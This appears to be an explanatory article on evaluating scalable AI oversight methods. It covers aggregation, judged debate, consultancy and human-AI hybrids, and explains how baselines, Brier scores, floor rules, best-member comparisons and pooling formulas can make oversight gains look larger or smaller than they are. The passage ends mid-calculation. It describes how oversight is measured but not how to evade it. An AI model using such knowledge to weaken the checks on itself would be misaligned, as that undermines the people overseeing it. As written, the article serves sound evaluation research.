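# Choosing fair baselines for claims that aggregation or amplification improves AI oversight

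## What a claim of better oversight is compared with

Overseeing an AI system means judging its work: whether an answer is true, whether a piece of code is safe to run, whether a plan stays within the rules. Developers use these judgments to train models, evaluate new ones and catch harmful behaviour after release. The overseer is the person, model or group that makes the judgment. Oversight becomes hard when the system knows more about the subject than the overseer, or produces more than the overseer can read, because a wrong answer may then look as good as a right one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for supervision that stays reliable as models reach and pass human ability.

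Proposed methods fall into three families. The first, aggregation, combines several judgments of the same question by averaging, voting or a fitted formula, in the hope that their errors partly cancel. The second has models argue. In judged debate, two models argue before a separate and usually weaker overseer, the judge, who gives the verdict. In consultancy, a common comparison for debate, one model argues for one answer. Multi-agent debate has no judge, and the models read and revise one another's answers and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes it from judged debate for this reason. The third family gives people AI help directly, such as a critique of the output or a list of relevant evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses hybridisation alongside such assistance. In hybridisation,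 people and models label items separately, and a rule then combines their labels or decides whose label to use. Amplification is the general term for using AI help to let overseers judge work that they could not judge as well alone.

Reports on all these methods usually claim a gain, which is the method's score minus the score of an alternative, called the baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control and warns that a weak one can make a mediocre method look strong, while an unfair one can make a good method look weak.

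### Accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answers. For an overseer who reviews 50 outputs and judges 41 of them correctly, the calculation is:

correct verdicts: 41 of 50  
accuracy: 41 / 50 = 0.82, or 82%

Overseers who state probabilities need another measure. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not:

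squared gaps: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09  
Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Lower Brier scores are better, so a method that improves on its baseline shows a negative difference. Accuracy would count both forecasts as correct, and would do the same for forecasts of 51% and 49%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore accepts accuracy on yes-or-no forecasts only as a sanity check. The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its actual belief (*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, 2026). Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty instead would worsen the expected score to 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

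### Four claims and their baselines

A claim that a method "improves oversight" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The most modest claim is that the method helps a particular overseer. The baseline for this claim is the same overseer answering the same questions without help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, showed them a debate between two copies of a strong model, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These participants gained 16.3 points, partly because they started low. The study was designed so that about half of them began with a false general belief that made the wrong statement attractive. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so accuracy after the debate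 was 7.6 points above chance.

Researchers often use consultancy as the baseline instead of the unaided overseer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate outperformed consultancy on every task they tried, but they added that consultancy was probably a weak baseline because their consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. On questions without a hidden source text, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Outperforming consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate helps the judge.

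Another claim is that interaction between models adds something. A discussion among several models produces more answers and lets the models exchange reasons. Only the exchange requires discussion, so the baseline should be the same models answering separately, with their answers pooled. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made this comparison for ten teams of small models in multi-agent debate. A vote over the members' separate first answers scored 84.6%. After one exchange of answers, the teams scored 87.2%, a gain of 2.6 points, and further rounds brought no more improvement.

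A claim that the method is worth its cost needs a different baseline, equal spending on something simpler, because the money spent on the exchange could have bought more separate answers. Across 80 three-model teams, Ferreira and colleagues compared three rounds of debate, nine answers in all, with a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Their data are consistent with the interaction claim but not with the cost claim, so evidence for one should not be treated as evidence for the other.

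Matching methods on compute also requires choosing a unit. Ferreira and colleagues matched debate among copies of one model to voting by number of answers, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), since every member rereads its peers' answers in each round. Another simple baseline is a longer attempt by one model. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single Qwen model with a larger output allowance and an instruction to try several approaches reached 66.7% on a set of hard exam questions using 619 tokens, while debate reached 60.7% using 17,401. The prompts also differed, which may explain some of the gap in accuracy but hardly the gap in tokens. Matching does not always favour the simpler method. Elasky and colleagues added a second independent consultant to match the extra answer that debate generates, and this did not close the gap between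 consultancy and debate on coding tasks.

The most ambitious claim is that the method is the best available. To support it, the method has to beat both the strongest single member or model and the best known pool. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the numbers needed to test such a claim. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. Individual raters averaged 75.1%, a majority vote reached 80.6%, and an AI rater alone reached 87.7%. The best system kept the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and sent the rest to people who could see evidence the AI had gathered. It scored 91.3%, which is 16.2 points above the average rater, 10.7 above the vote and 3.6 above the AI alone. Only the last gain bears on whether the system is the best available.

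Combinations of people and models that outperform the better of the two alone are hard to find. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested 260 ways of routing questions between people and models on safety-related tasks. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each configuration, the combination averaged 0.3 points below the better source.

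The choice of participants can determine in advance whether a claim of better oversight holds. Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant for difficult exam questions, and individual accuracy rose from 57.2% unaided to 75.4%. A pooled vote of the assisted participants reached 78.0%. These figures exclude one participant who had scored 84% unaided. The exclusion suits the experiment's purpose, which was to study overseers who lack knowledge that the model has. The results support the claim that the assistant helped such people, but not that people with an assistant are the most accurate overseers available, since the excluded participant did better without one.

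| Claim | Baseline | What a gain over this baseline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The method helps this overseer | The same overseer, unaided | Whether a cheaper aid would help as much |
| Interaction adds something | The same members' separate answers, pooled | Whether the exchange repays its cost |
| The method is worth its cost | Equal spending on something simpler | Whether a stronger model or pool does better |
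| The method is the best available | The strongest single member or model, and the best known pool | Whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra expense |

Studies of people working with AI use "augmentation" for a gain over the person alone and "synergy" for a gain over the better of the person and the AI.

### Floor baselines

The floor baseline is a rule that needs no skill, and it is weaker than all four of the other comparisons. If a method doesn't beat this baseline, there is no evidence that it improves oversight, even if it beats the others.

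For probabilities, the simplest floor is a forecaster who always says 50%. Each forecast is 0.5 away from the outcome, so the Brier score is 0.5² = 0.25 on any set of yes-or-no questions. A floor that is harder to beat is a forecaster who always states the base rate, the share of such events that happen. If that share is b, the forecaster is off by 1 − b on a fraction b of the questions and off by b on the rest, so the expected score is b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b). For events that happen one time in ten, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

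The choice between these two floors can greatly change how good a result looks. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a "lazy" forecaster that any serious one should beat, and a skill score that expresses the improvement as a fraction of the lazy forecaster's own score. A system that scores 0.08 on those one-in-ten events has a skill of (0.25 − 0.08) / 0.25, or 68%, against the constant 50%, but only (0.09 − 0.08) / 0.09, or 11%, against the base rate.

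Verdicts have the same kind of floor. If 80% of a model's outputs are sound, an overseer who approves everything without reading it has an accuracy of 80%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad. One judge catches 40 of the bad outputs and raises no false alarms. Its accuracy is 84%, even though it missed 160 of the 200 bad outputs. A second judge catches 50 and raises 20 false alarms, and its accuracy is lower, at 83%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of bad outputs caught and the share of good outputs passed. By that measure, approving everything scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 50%, the first judge scores 60% and the second 61%, so both judges are close to the floor and the second now ranks higher.

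In debate and consultancy experiments, the floor for judge accuracy tends to rise with the strength of the model, because the judge can copy the model's answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tried chose the correct side more than 90% of the time, so this judge would have been more than 90% accurate. They conclude that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing such protocols. They propose measuring how much more strongly the judge believes a model arguing for the true answer than one arguing for the false answer, a difference that is zero for a judge who believes everything.

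This objection has merit, and it also affects how to read a comparison with a strong model alone, since the model's accuracy is exactly what the copying rule would achieve. An overseer who scores lower has made the labels worse on the test questions. That alone is not a reason to drop the overseer, because the test measures a model that mostly answers truthfully, and oversight is partly for cases when a model does not. It is sensible to report both the copying floor and how often the overseer rejected the model's wrong answers.

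### When two arms are comparable

Even with the right baseline, an experiment can lead to a wrong conclusion if its two arms (the method and its baseline) differ in something besides the method. Both arms must have the same questions, information, date, budget and tuning effort.

Scores depend on which questions are used, because difficulty varies from set to set. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 on events with even odds and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Scores of 0.10 on one set and 0.15 on another therefore don't show which forecaster is better. Bowman and colleagues tested the assisted and unaided arms on different random samples of 100 questions. Chance differences between samples of that size could move the result by several points, though probably not by the 18 they found. Elasky and colleagues reduced this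 risk by keeping, for each pair of models, only the questions that every format had completed.

Debate experiments break the condition of equal information more often than any other, sometimes on purpose. In some tasks the debaters can read an article and the judge cannot. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this a weak baseline problem because the judge working alone sees less than the judge who hears the debate, so any gain may come from the quotations rather than the arguing. Kenton and colleagues ran the needed control, in which the judge answers directly with access to the article, and it beat debate for every judge model. Mismatches also arise by accident. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the stand-alone models could search the web on two factual datasets, but the assistants that helped the human raters could not. Comparing assisted raters with those models on those datasets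 mixes the effect of assistance with the effect of search.

The date matters most obviously in forecasting, where a forecast made a week later can use an extra week of news. It also matters for human overseers, because people improve with practice. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters averaged 75.1% in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one. Their best system scored 91.3% using ratings collected after the first wave, when earlier participants could take part again. They compared it with a version that used unaided ratings from the first wave and scored 89.3%, so practice may explain some of the two-point difference. Another experiment gives better evidence that the assistance worked, because separate groups rated with and without it during the same period. On sentences where the AI was unsure, raters who saw its evidence averaged 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for the unaided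 group.

To claim that a method is more efficient, a report must compare it with the baseline on a common budget that counts everything each method uses, including human reading time, discarded attempts and the calls needed to choose among drafts. To claim only that the method helps a particular overseer, the report can compare methods that used unequal resources, as long as it states the difference.

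Tuning is harder to check, because the people who propose a method also run its baseline. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) notes that researchers can unintentionally handicap a baseline by fixing a setting that happens to suit the new method, and that the least careful experiments tend to produce the most impressive results. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, asks whether researchers selected the baselines by the same procedure as the new model. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers he collected reported at least one result for a method that was significantly worse than a result already published for that method. The figure relies on automatic extraction and may include some incompatible set-ups. It also covers models of networks and molecules, not AI oversight,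 so it shows only how common the problem can become when nobody checks.

Two oversight experiments show how large such effects can be. Elasky and colleagues first found that debate led consultancy by 14.0 points on one pair of models. When they gave the judge a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose and the lead shrank to 7.3 points. Ferreira and colleagues found an error that put debate at a disadvantage. Long transcripts had exceeded the software's length limit without any warning. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it.

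### One result, three readings

Suppose a laboratory has 200 medical summaries written by a model, and half of them contain a factual error. A reviewer working alone judges 136 correctly, or 68%. The laboratory then has two copies of a strong model debate each summary in front of the reviewer, who now judges 160 correctly, or 80%. Both results are better than the 50% the reviewer would score by approving every summary.

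The debate scores 12 points higher than the unaided reviewer, so the laboratory could truthfully announce a large improvement. But counting reading time and the model's fees, each debated verdict costs as much as five ordinary reviews. When the laboratory spends that money on five unaided reviewers and takes a majority vote, it gets 156 summaries right, or 78%, and the debate's advantage falls to 2 points. When the strong model judges the summaries by itself, it gets 170 right, or 85%, which is 5 points better than the debate.

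All three differences are correct, and they describe the same debate. The 12-point gain is the relevant figure if the laboratory must keep a single reviewer for each summary and can afford the debates. If the laboratory can divide its budget as it likes, the relevant figure is the 2-point gain, which is four verdicts on 200 summaries. The 5-point loss rules out any claim that the debate is the most accurate method available. That loss would justify letting the model work unsupervised only if the laboratory also had reason to trust the model on summaries whose errors nobody has marked in advance.

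## The average member and the best member as baselines

A group's pooled judgment can be compared with the average score of its members or with the score of its best member, and the two baselines can give very different impressions of how much pooling helps. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, a majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time. The members averaged 67.5% and the best member scored 71.8%, so the vote beat the average member by 4.5 percentage points and the best member by 0.2.

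### The gain over the average member

On the Brier score, the simple average of the members' probabilities always does at least as well as the members do on average. The proof takes a few lines. Let pᵢ be one member's forecast, m the mean of all the forecasts, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Each member's error splits into two parts, which can then be squared:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)  
(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

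Averaging the second line over all members removes the middle term, because the gaps between the forecasts and their own mean add up to zero. This leaves:

members' average squared error = variance of the forecasts + squared error of the mean

The error of the mean is therefore the members' average error minus the variance of their forecasts. Take four forecasters who give 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 to an event that happens:

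members' squared errors: 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.49, average 0.21  
squared gaps from the mean of 0.6: 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, average 0.05  
squared error of the mean: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 = 0.21 − 0.05

The pool beats the average member by 0.05. If the event had not happened, the members' average error would have been 0.41 and the pooled error 0.36, which is the same gain. The gain equals the variance of the members' forecasts, so anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known. It measures how much the members disagree and can be positive even when they know nothing. Four members who each write down a random number between 0 and 1 can expect to score 0.333 individually and 0.271 as a pool. Their pool improves on the average member by about 0.06 but is still worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Beating the average member on the Brier score is guaranteed whenever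 members disagree, so it is no evidence for a method.

The gain doesn't require one member's mistake to offset another's. When two people estimate a quantity such as a weight, they can err on opposite sides of the truth, and their average is then closer to the truth than they are on average. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020) calls this "bracketing". A probability cannot be above an outcome of 1 or below an outcome of 0, so on any single yes-or-no event all the members err in the same direction. The four forecasters' probabilities are an average of 0.4 away from the outcome, and so is their pool. The whole gain of 0.05 comes from squaring these distances, which penalises large misses more than proportionately.

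The identity is often called the diversity prediction theorem, and the minus sign in front of its variance term does not mean that a more varied group must be more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the variance and the average error both depend on the same forecasts, so nobody can raise one and hold the other fixed. It disputes, among others, the political theorist Landemore's claim that a unit of extra diversity reduces a group's error by as much as a unit of extra ability. In the paper's counterexample, the variance of two forecasts rises from 0.04 to 0.14, and the squared error of their mean also rises, from 0.0025 to 0.1056.

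A pool can get worse while its lead over the average member grows. If the forecaster at 0.3 moves to 0.1, the average error of the four forecasters rises from 0.21 to 0.29 and the pooled error rises from 0.16 to 0.2025. The pool's lead, which equals the variance of the forecasts, grows from 0.05 to 0.0875.

The objection is mathematically correct, but it leaves open whether varied groups tend to be more accurate in practice. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, tested this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. For forecasts of gross domestic product, the crowd's error tended to be larger when the economists disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead. Turbulent quarters probably increase both disagreement and error, so the correlation is not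 evidence that diversity does harm.

Discussion between members can also produce a misleading gain. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the identity before and after members talk, and shows that the change in their average error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. Suppose the four forecasters talk and all settle on 0.6. Their average error falls from 0.21 to 0.16, although the mean forecast hasn't moved. A study that reports only how much the average member improved during a discussion may be measuring only agreement. The mean of the forecasts from before the discussion is a better baseline, because convergence alone cannot beat it.

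### Majority votes carry no guarantee

The identity applies to averages of numbers, and a majority vote on verdicts can do worse than its average member. Consider three judges who make their mistakes independently and are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, or 64.8%

For three judges who are each right 40% of the time, the same calculation gives:

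0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, or 35.2%

Voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges have. According to the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), as a group of independent voters grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if the voters are better than chance and zero if they are worse.

Most tests mix easy and hard questions, so voting can help on some questions and hurt on others in the same test. If each judge gets 80% of the easy half right and 40% of a deceptive half right, a single judge scores 60% overall, and a majority vote of five independent judges scores 63%. A very large group gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong, so it scores about 50%. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos) shows by simulation and analysis that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate when difficulty varies like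 this.

When reviewers vote, the independence of their mistakes matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose three reviewers check ten outputs. All three are right on four of them, and only one is right on each of the other six, with each reviewer right on two of those six. Every reviewer scores 60%, but the majority vote scores 40%. If the same eighteen correct verdicts fell two each on nine outputs, the majority would score 90%. Language models often make the same mistakes, and if the reviewers always did, the vote would score 60%, the same as any one of them.

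Beating the average member therefore means more for a vote than for an average of probabilities, which does so automatically. It is still a low bar, since hardly anyone who could choose among reviewers would pick one at random. Kohli notes that PoLL, an earlier proposal for panels of AI judges, compared the panels with the average individual judge.

### Economists against their own crowd

Reia and Fontanari tested a stronger claim, suggested by popular accounts of the wisdom of crowds, that the crowd beats most or all of the individuals in it. They took 8,650 sets of forecasts from the Philadelphia survey, covering ten economic indicators and five time ranges, and compared the mean of each set with every forecast in it. The crowd beat every individual in 1.7% of the sets and most individuals in 66.8%. In one forecast of gross domestic product, 85% of the 39 participants did better than the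 crowd, because four very wrong estimates had pulled the mean away from the true value. The identity held there too, since the same four estimates also inflated the members' average error.

Reia and Fontanari conclude that the crowd's reputation comes mainly from people selectively remembering its successes. However, how often the crowd beats most of its members is more informative than how often it beats all of them, because on a single question with several dozen participants, somebody will usually land near the truth by luck. In Reia and Fontanari's simulation of ideal forecasters, whose errors scattered evenly around the right answer, the crowd beat every member only 16.3% of the time but beat most of them 99.8% of the time. The crowd of real economists beat most of its members only 66.8% of the time, which suggests that real economists often err in the same direction.

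Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, later analyzed 15,455 sets of forecasts from the same survey and found an average error of about 20% for the crowd and 22% for a randomly selected economist. The winners of the individual contests averaged 15%, but the winner changes from one contest to the next, so nobody could have picked them all in advance. They also point out that a median, unlike a mean, always beats at least half of the members. If the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every lower estimate. Reporting that a median forecast "beats most members" is therefore nearly as uninformative as reporting that a mean beats the average member.

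Comparing a pool with its members question by question can also understate how accurate it would be for someone who relied on it for years. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) followed eleven economists through 24 half-yearly forecasts of an interest rate. Over the whole period, the plain average of the eleven forecasts was more accurate than all but three of the economists.

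### The best member in hindsight

Finding those three economists after the period has ended is easy. The best member in hindsight is the one with the top score on the test questions themselves, and this baseline is too strong because the top score includes luck. Suppose ten reviewers each have a true accuracy of 80% and each judge 100 items. Chance alone gives a reviewer's score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The highest of ten independent scores lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

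80 + 1.54 × 4 ≈ 86%

The top score is 86% partly because of luck, and no reviewer in the group has a true accuracy that high. A vote with a true accuracy of 84% would be more accurate than every reviewer, but it would still usually score below the top individual score. Testing each reviewer on more items reduces this distortion. With 1,000 items per reviewer, luck adds about 2 points to the top score instead of 6.

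This calculation helps interpret Kohli's other results, which also use the judge with the top score on the test items. The vote of nine models scored 6.5 points below that judge on a second dataset, SNLI, and 2.5 points below it on a third, AlphaNLI. With 1,000 items in each, luck would raise the top score among nine equally good judges by less than 2 points. Luck could therefore explain much of the 2.5-point gap, but not the 6.5-point one.

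Picking the best performer after seeing the results can also favour the pool. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model panel scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. The panel was the best of ten formed from the top five judges, so both scores include some luck, and the 0.06-point difference is too small to show which would do better on new questions.

Beating the member that proved best in hindsight is a severe test, so the result is worth reporting when a method fixed in advance does it. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark for German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A failure is harder to interpret, because the best member may have scored highest by luck.

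### Choosing the best member beforehand

The remedy is to choose the best member on one set of questions and score it on another. Its score will usually be lower on the second set, because a top score combines skill with good luck and only the skill carries over. This pattern is called regression to the mean. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

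How far a score should fall depends on how much of the spread in members' scores comes from skill. Suppose reviewers average 80%, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck on 100 items adds a standard deviation of 4 points. Skill accounts for 3² / (3² + 4²) = 36% of the variance in scores, so the best estimate for a reviewer who scored 88% is 80 + 0.36 × 8, or about 83%. If the reviewer had scored 88% on 400 items, luck would have a standard deviation of only 2 points, skill would account for 69% of the variance, and the estimate would be about 85.5%.

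The strength of the best-member baseline depends on how many questions are used to select that member. Choosing the "best" reviewer from their results on ten questions is almost the same as choosing at random, so the baseline's performance falls towards that of the average member. A fair comparison uses at least as much data to choose the single member as to tune the pool.

The researcher divides the questions into a selection set and a test set before looking at any scores. The researcher uses the selection set to pick the single member and to settle everything adjustable about the pool, including who belongs to it and any weights. The single member and the pool then each answer the test questions once. Questions that share a source, such as several about the same article, should go in the same set, or information about the test questions will leak into the selection.

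If there are too few questions to set half aside, the two halves can swap roles, and the researcher averages the two results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does something similar over 50 halvings of its data. It tests a cascade, in which a cheap model gives the first verdict and escalates some cases to a more expensive judge. For each condition, it reports the cascade's gain over the best single judge both with the cut-off for escalation chosen in hindsight and on held-out data. It also reports the share of halvings in which the held-out gain was positive. Readers can then see how much of the gain depended on hindsight. The 50 halvings are not independent experiments, though, because they reuse the same items.

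Forecasts need to be split by date, because a random split would use later events to choose a forecaster for earlier ones. Petropoulos and colleagues describe a "rolling origin" procedure for testing forecasting models that also works for choosing a member. The researcher chooses a member using all the questions up to some date, tests that member on the next batch, adds the batch to the history and repeats.

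A judge chosen well for one kind of question may still do worse than the panel's vote on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's nine judges on SNLI, where it scored 84.2%. On MNLI, which uses the same task with sentences from other sources, it scored 68.3%, while the panel's vote scored 72.0%.

### Small groups selected for past accuracy

Choosing several good members instead of one reduces the risk of picking someone who was just lucky, and their errors can still partly cancel. Mannes and colleagues compared the strategies on 40 sets of numerical estimates from laboratory experiments and on about 28,000 economists' forecasts of six indicators. They chose members using only earlier rounds. The table gives each strategy's error as a fraction of the average judge's error, so lower is better. The figures for small groups are averages over groups of two to ten.

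| Strategy | Experiments | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best member in the latest round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best member over past rounds | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small group, best in the latest round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small group, best over past rounds | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The average of everyone beat the member with the best past record on both kinds of data, however that member was chosen. Small groups also beat that member, but their lead over the average of everyone was clearly larger than chance only for the economists, and only when selection used the latest round.

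Other studies have found that small groups identified in advance can beat the full crowd. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, by Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, found this in a large prediction contest that involved both skill and luck, and *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) recommends small, select crowds for both prediction markets and polls. This advice assumes a large pool to select from. Soll says in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that it is meant for cases with 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people. A panel of five AI judges leaves much less room for selection.

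The most accurate individuals do not always make the best group, since they may repeat one another's judgments. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measures each person's contribution by how much worse the crowd would have scored without them. Using 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events, it found that a crowd weighted by contribution beat both an unweighted crowd and one weighted by individual accuracy. Something similar holds for AI judges. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started from panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, yet accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Gains this small need to be confirmed on new items, because 32 models can form 201,376 different panels of five and a search among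 them can find small gains by luck.

Choosing the best selection method in hindsight can exaggerate its advantage, just as choosing the best member in hindsight can. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) tested ten methods on European and American economic forecasts, choosing members using earlier quarters and testing them on later ones. The best method started with everyone and repeatedly removed the person whose absence most reduced the group's error. Its error was 26% below the full crowd's, while another method's was 22% above. Because the 26% is the best of ten results, a new user of that method should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

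Their data also show that the average member can be a weak baseline. The full crowd had a lower squared error than the average member in all 30 trials, as the identity requires, but it beat a member picked at random in only 16. A few very inaccurate members probably raised the average error well above that of a typical economist.

### When one expert is the better choice

Relying on one member is better than pooling when that member is much more accurate than the rest and can be recognised in advance. Suppose two forecasters make numerical estimates with independent errors that average out to zero. If the better forecaster has an expected squared error of a and the worse one b, their average has an expected squared error of (a + b) / 4. This is larger than a when b is more than three times a. Below that ratio, the average has a lower expected error than the better forecaster alone, so pooling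 can help despite large differences in skill, and weighted pooling can help despite even larger ones.

Whether majority voting looks like a success can depend on whether the baseline is the average member or the best one. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% by majority vote, well above any of them. If one independent judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is 9.2 points above the average member but 10.8 below the best one. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooled readings of spine images beat the best reader in the group when the readers were of similar skill, but did worse than the best reader when their skills differed too much.

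People tend to follow a single expert even when the average is more accurate. Mannes and colleagues let students choose between following one of eleven economists and following the average of all eleven. The students followed a single economist 80% of the time, which led to larger errors than the average did. In another test, 67 of 96 adults believed that the average of five forecasts would have the same error as the average forecaster.

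Relying on the best member is often more defensible with AI systems than with economists, because the differences between members are larger and show up on earlier tests. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater led the average human rater by 12.6 points, far too large a gap to be luck on 1,918 items. For a group like that, the AI rater alone is the baseline to beat, provided the researchers had grounds for choosing it before they saw the test scores.

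## Simple averages, weighted pools and extremized pools

The comparisons so far have used a simple average or a majority vote as the pool. Other formulas often do better and require only some extra arithmetic. A method can therefore beat the simple average and still lose to another pool calculated from the same forecasts.

### Five ways to pool probabilities

Suppose three reviewers estimate the chance that a model's answer is wrong, and they give 60%, 70% and 95%. Their simple average is 75%.

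The median is the middle forecast, 70%. It doesn't change when the most extreme member becomes more extreme, which helps when a crowd includes careless members. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared the mean and the median on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasters. For a survey of the general public, with about 49 answers per question, the mean had a Brier score of 0.159 and the median 0.145. For superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, the scores were 0.1123 and 0.1110. An AI system that scored 0.150 on these questions would beat the public's mean but not its median.

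A third pool averages log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of the odds. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

odds: 1.5, 2.33 and 19  
geometric mean: (1.5 × 2.33 × 19)^(1/3) = 4.05  
probability: 4.05 / 5.05 = 80%

The log-odds mean gives very confident members more influence than the simple average does. If the third reviewer moves from 95% to 99.9%, the simple average rises only from 75% to 77%, but the log-odds mean rises from 80% to 94%. A forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds and determines the result alone. Researchers should therefore cap the forecasts, for example at 1% and 99%, and choose the caps before they see any outcomes.

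An accuracy-weighted mean gives more weight to members with better records. One rule makes each member's weight proportional to one divided by their past Brier score. If the three reviewers had past scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the pool would be 71%.

The extremized pool multiplies the mean log-odds by a factor a > 1 before converting back to a probability. With a = 2, the odds of 4.05 become 4.05² = 16.4, or 94%. The Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament, used a pool of this kind.

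| Pool | Formula for the pooled probability P | Result for 60%, 70% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | P = (1/n) Σ pᵢ | 75% |
| Median | P = the middle pᵢ | 70% |
| Log-odds mean | logit(P) = (1/n) Σ logit(pᵢ) | 80% |
| Accuracy-weighted mean | P = Σ wᵢpᵢ, with weights that add up to 1 | 71% |
| Extremized pool | logit(P) = (a/n) Σ logit(pᵢ) | 94% with a = 2 |

The order runs roughly from weaker to stronger baselines, but it can change from one set of questions to another.

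An extremized pool can be more confident than its most confident member, but the log-odds mean cannot. This difference makes the two worth distinguishing, even though some authors call the log-odds mean itself a form of extremizing because it usually lies further from 50% than the simple average. Reports of an "extremized" pool should state the factor, since a factor of 1 gives the plain log-odds mean.

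### Why averages are too cautious

Suppose five forecasters each give 70% to an event that had even odds before anyone looked at the evidence. Every average of their forecasts is 70%, however it weights them. If all five read the same report, 70% is correct, because five copies of one opinion contain no more information than the original. But if each found a different piece of evidence, and the pieces are independent of one another given the outcome, the odds multiply:

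one forecaster's odds: 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3  
combined odds: (7/3)⁵ = 69.2  
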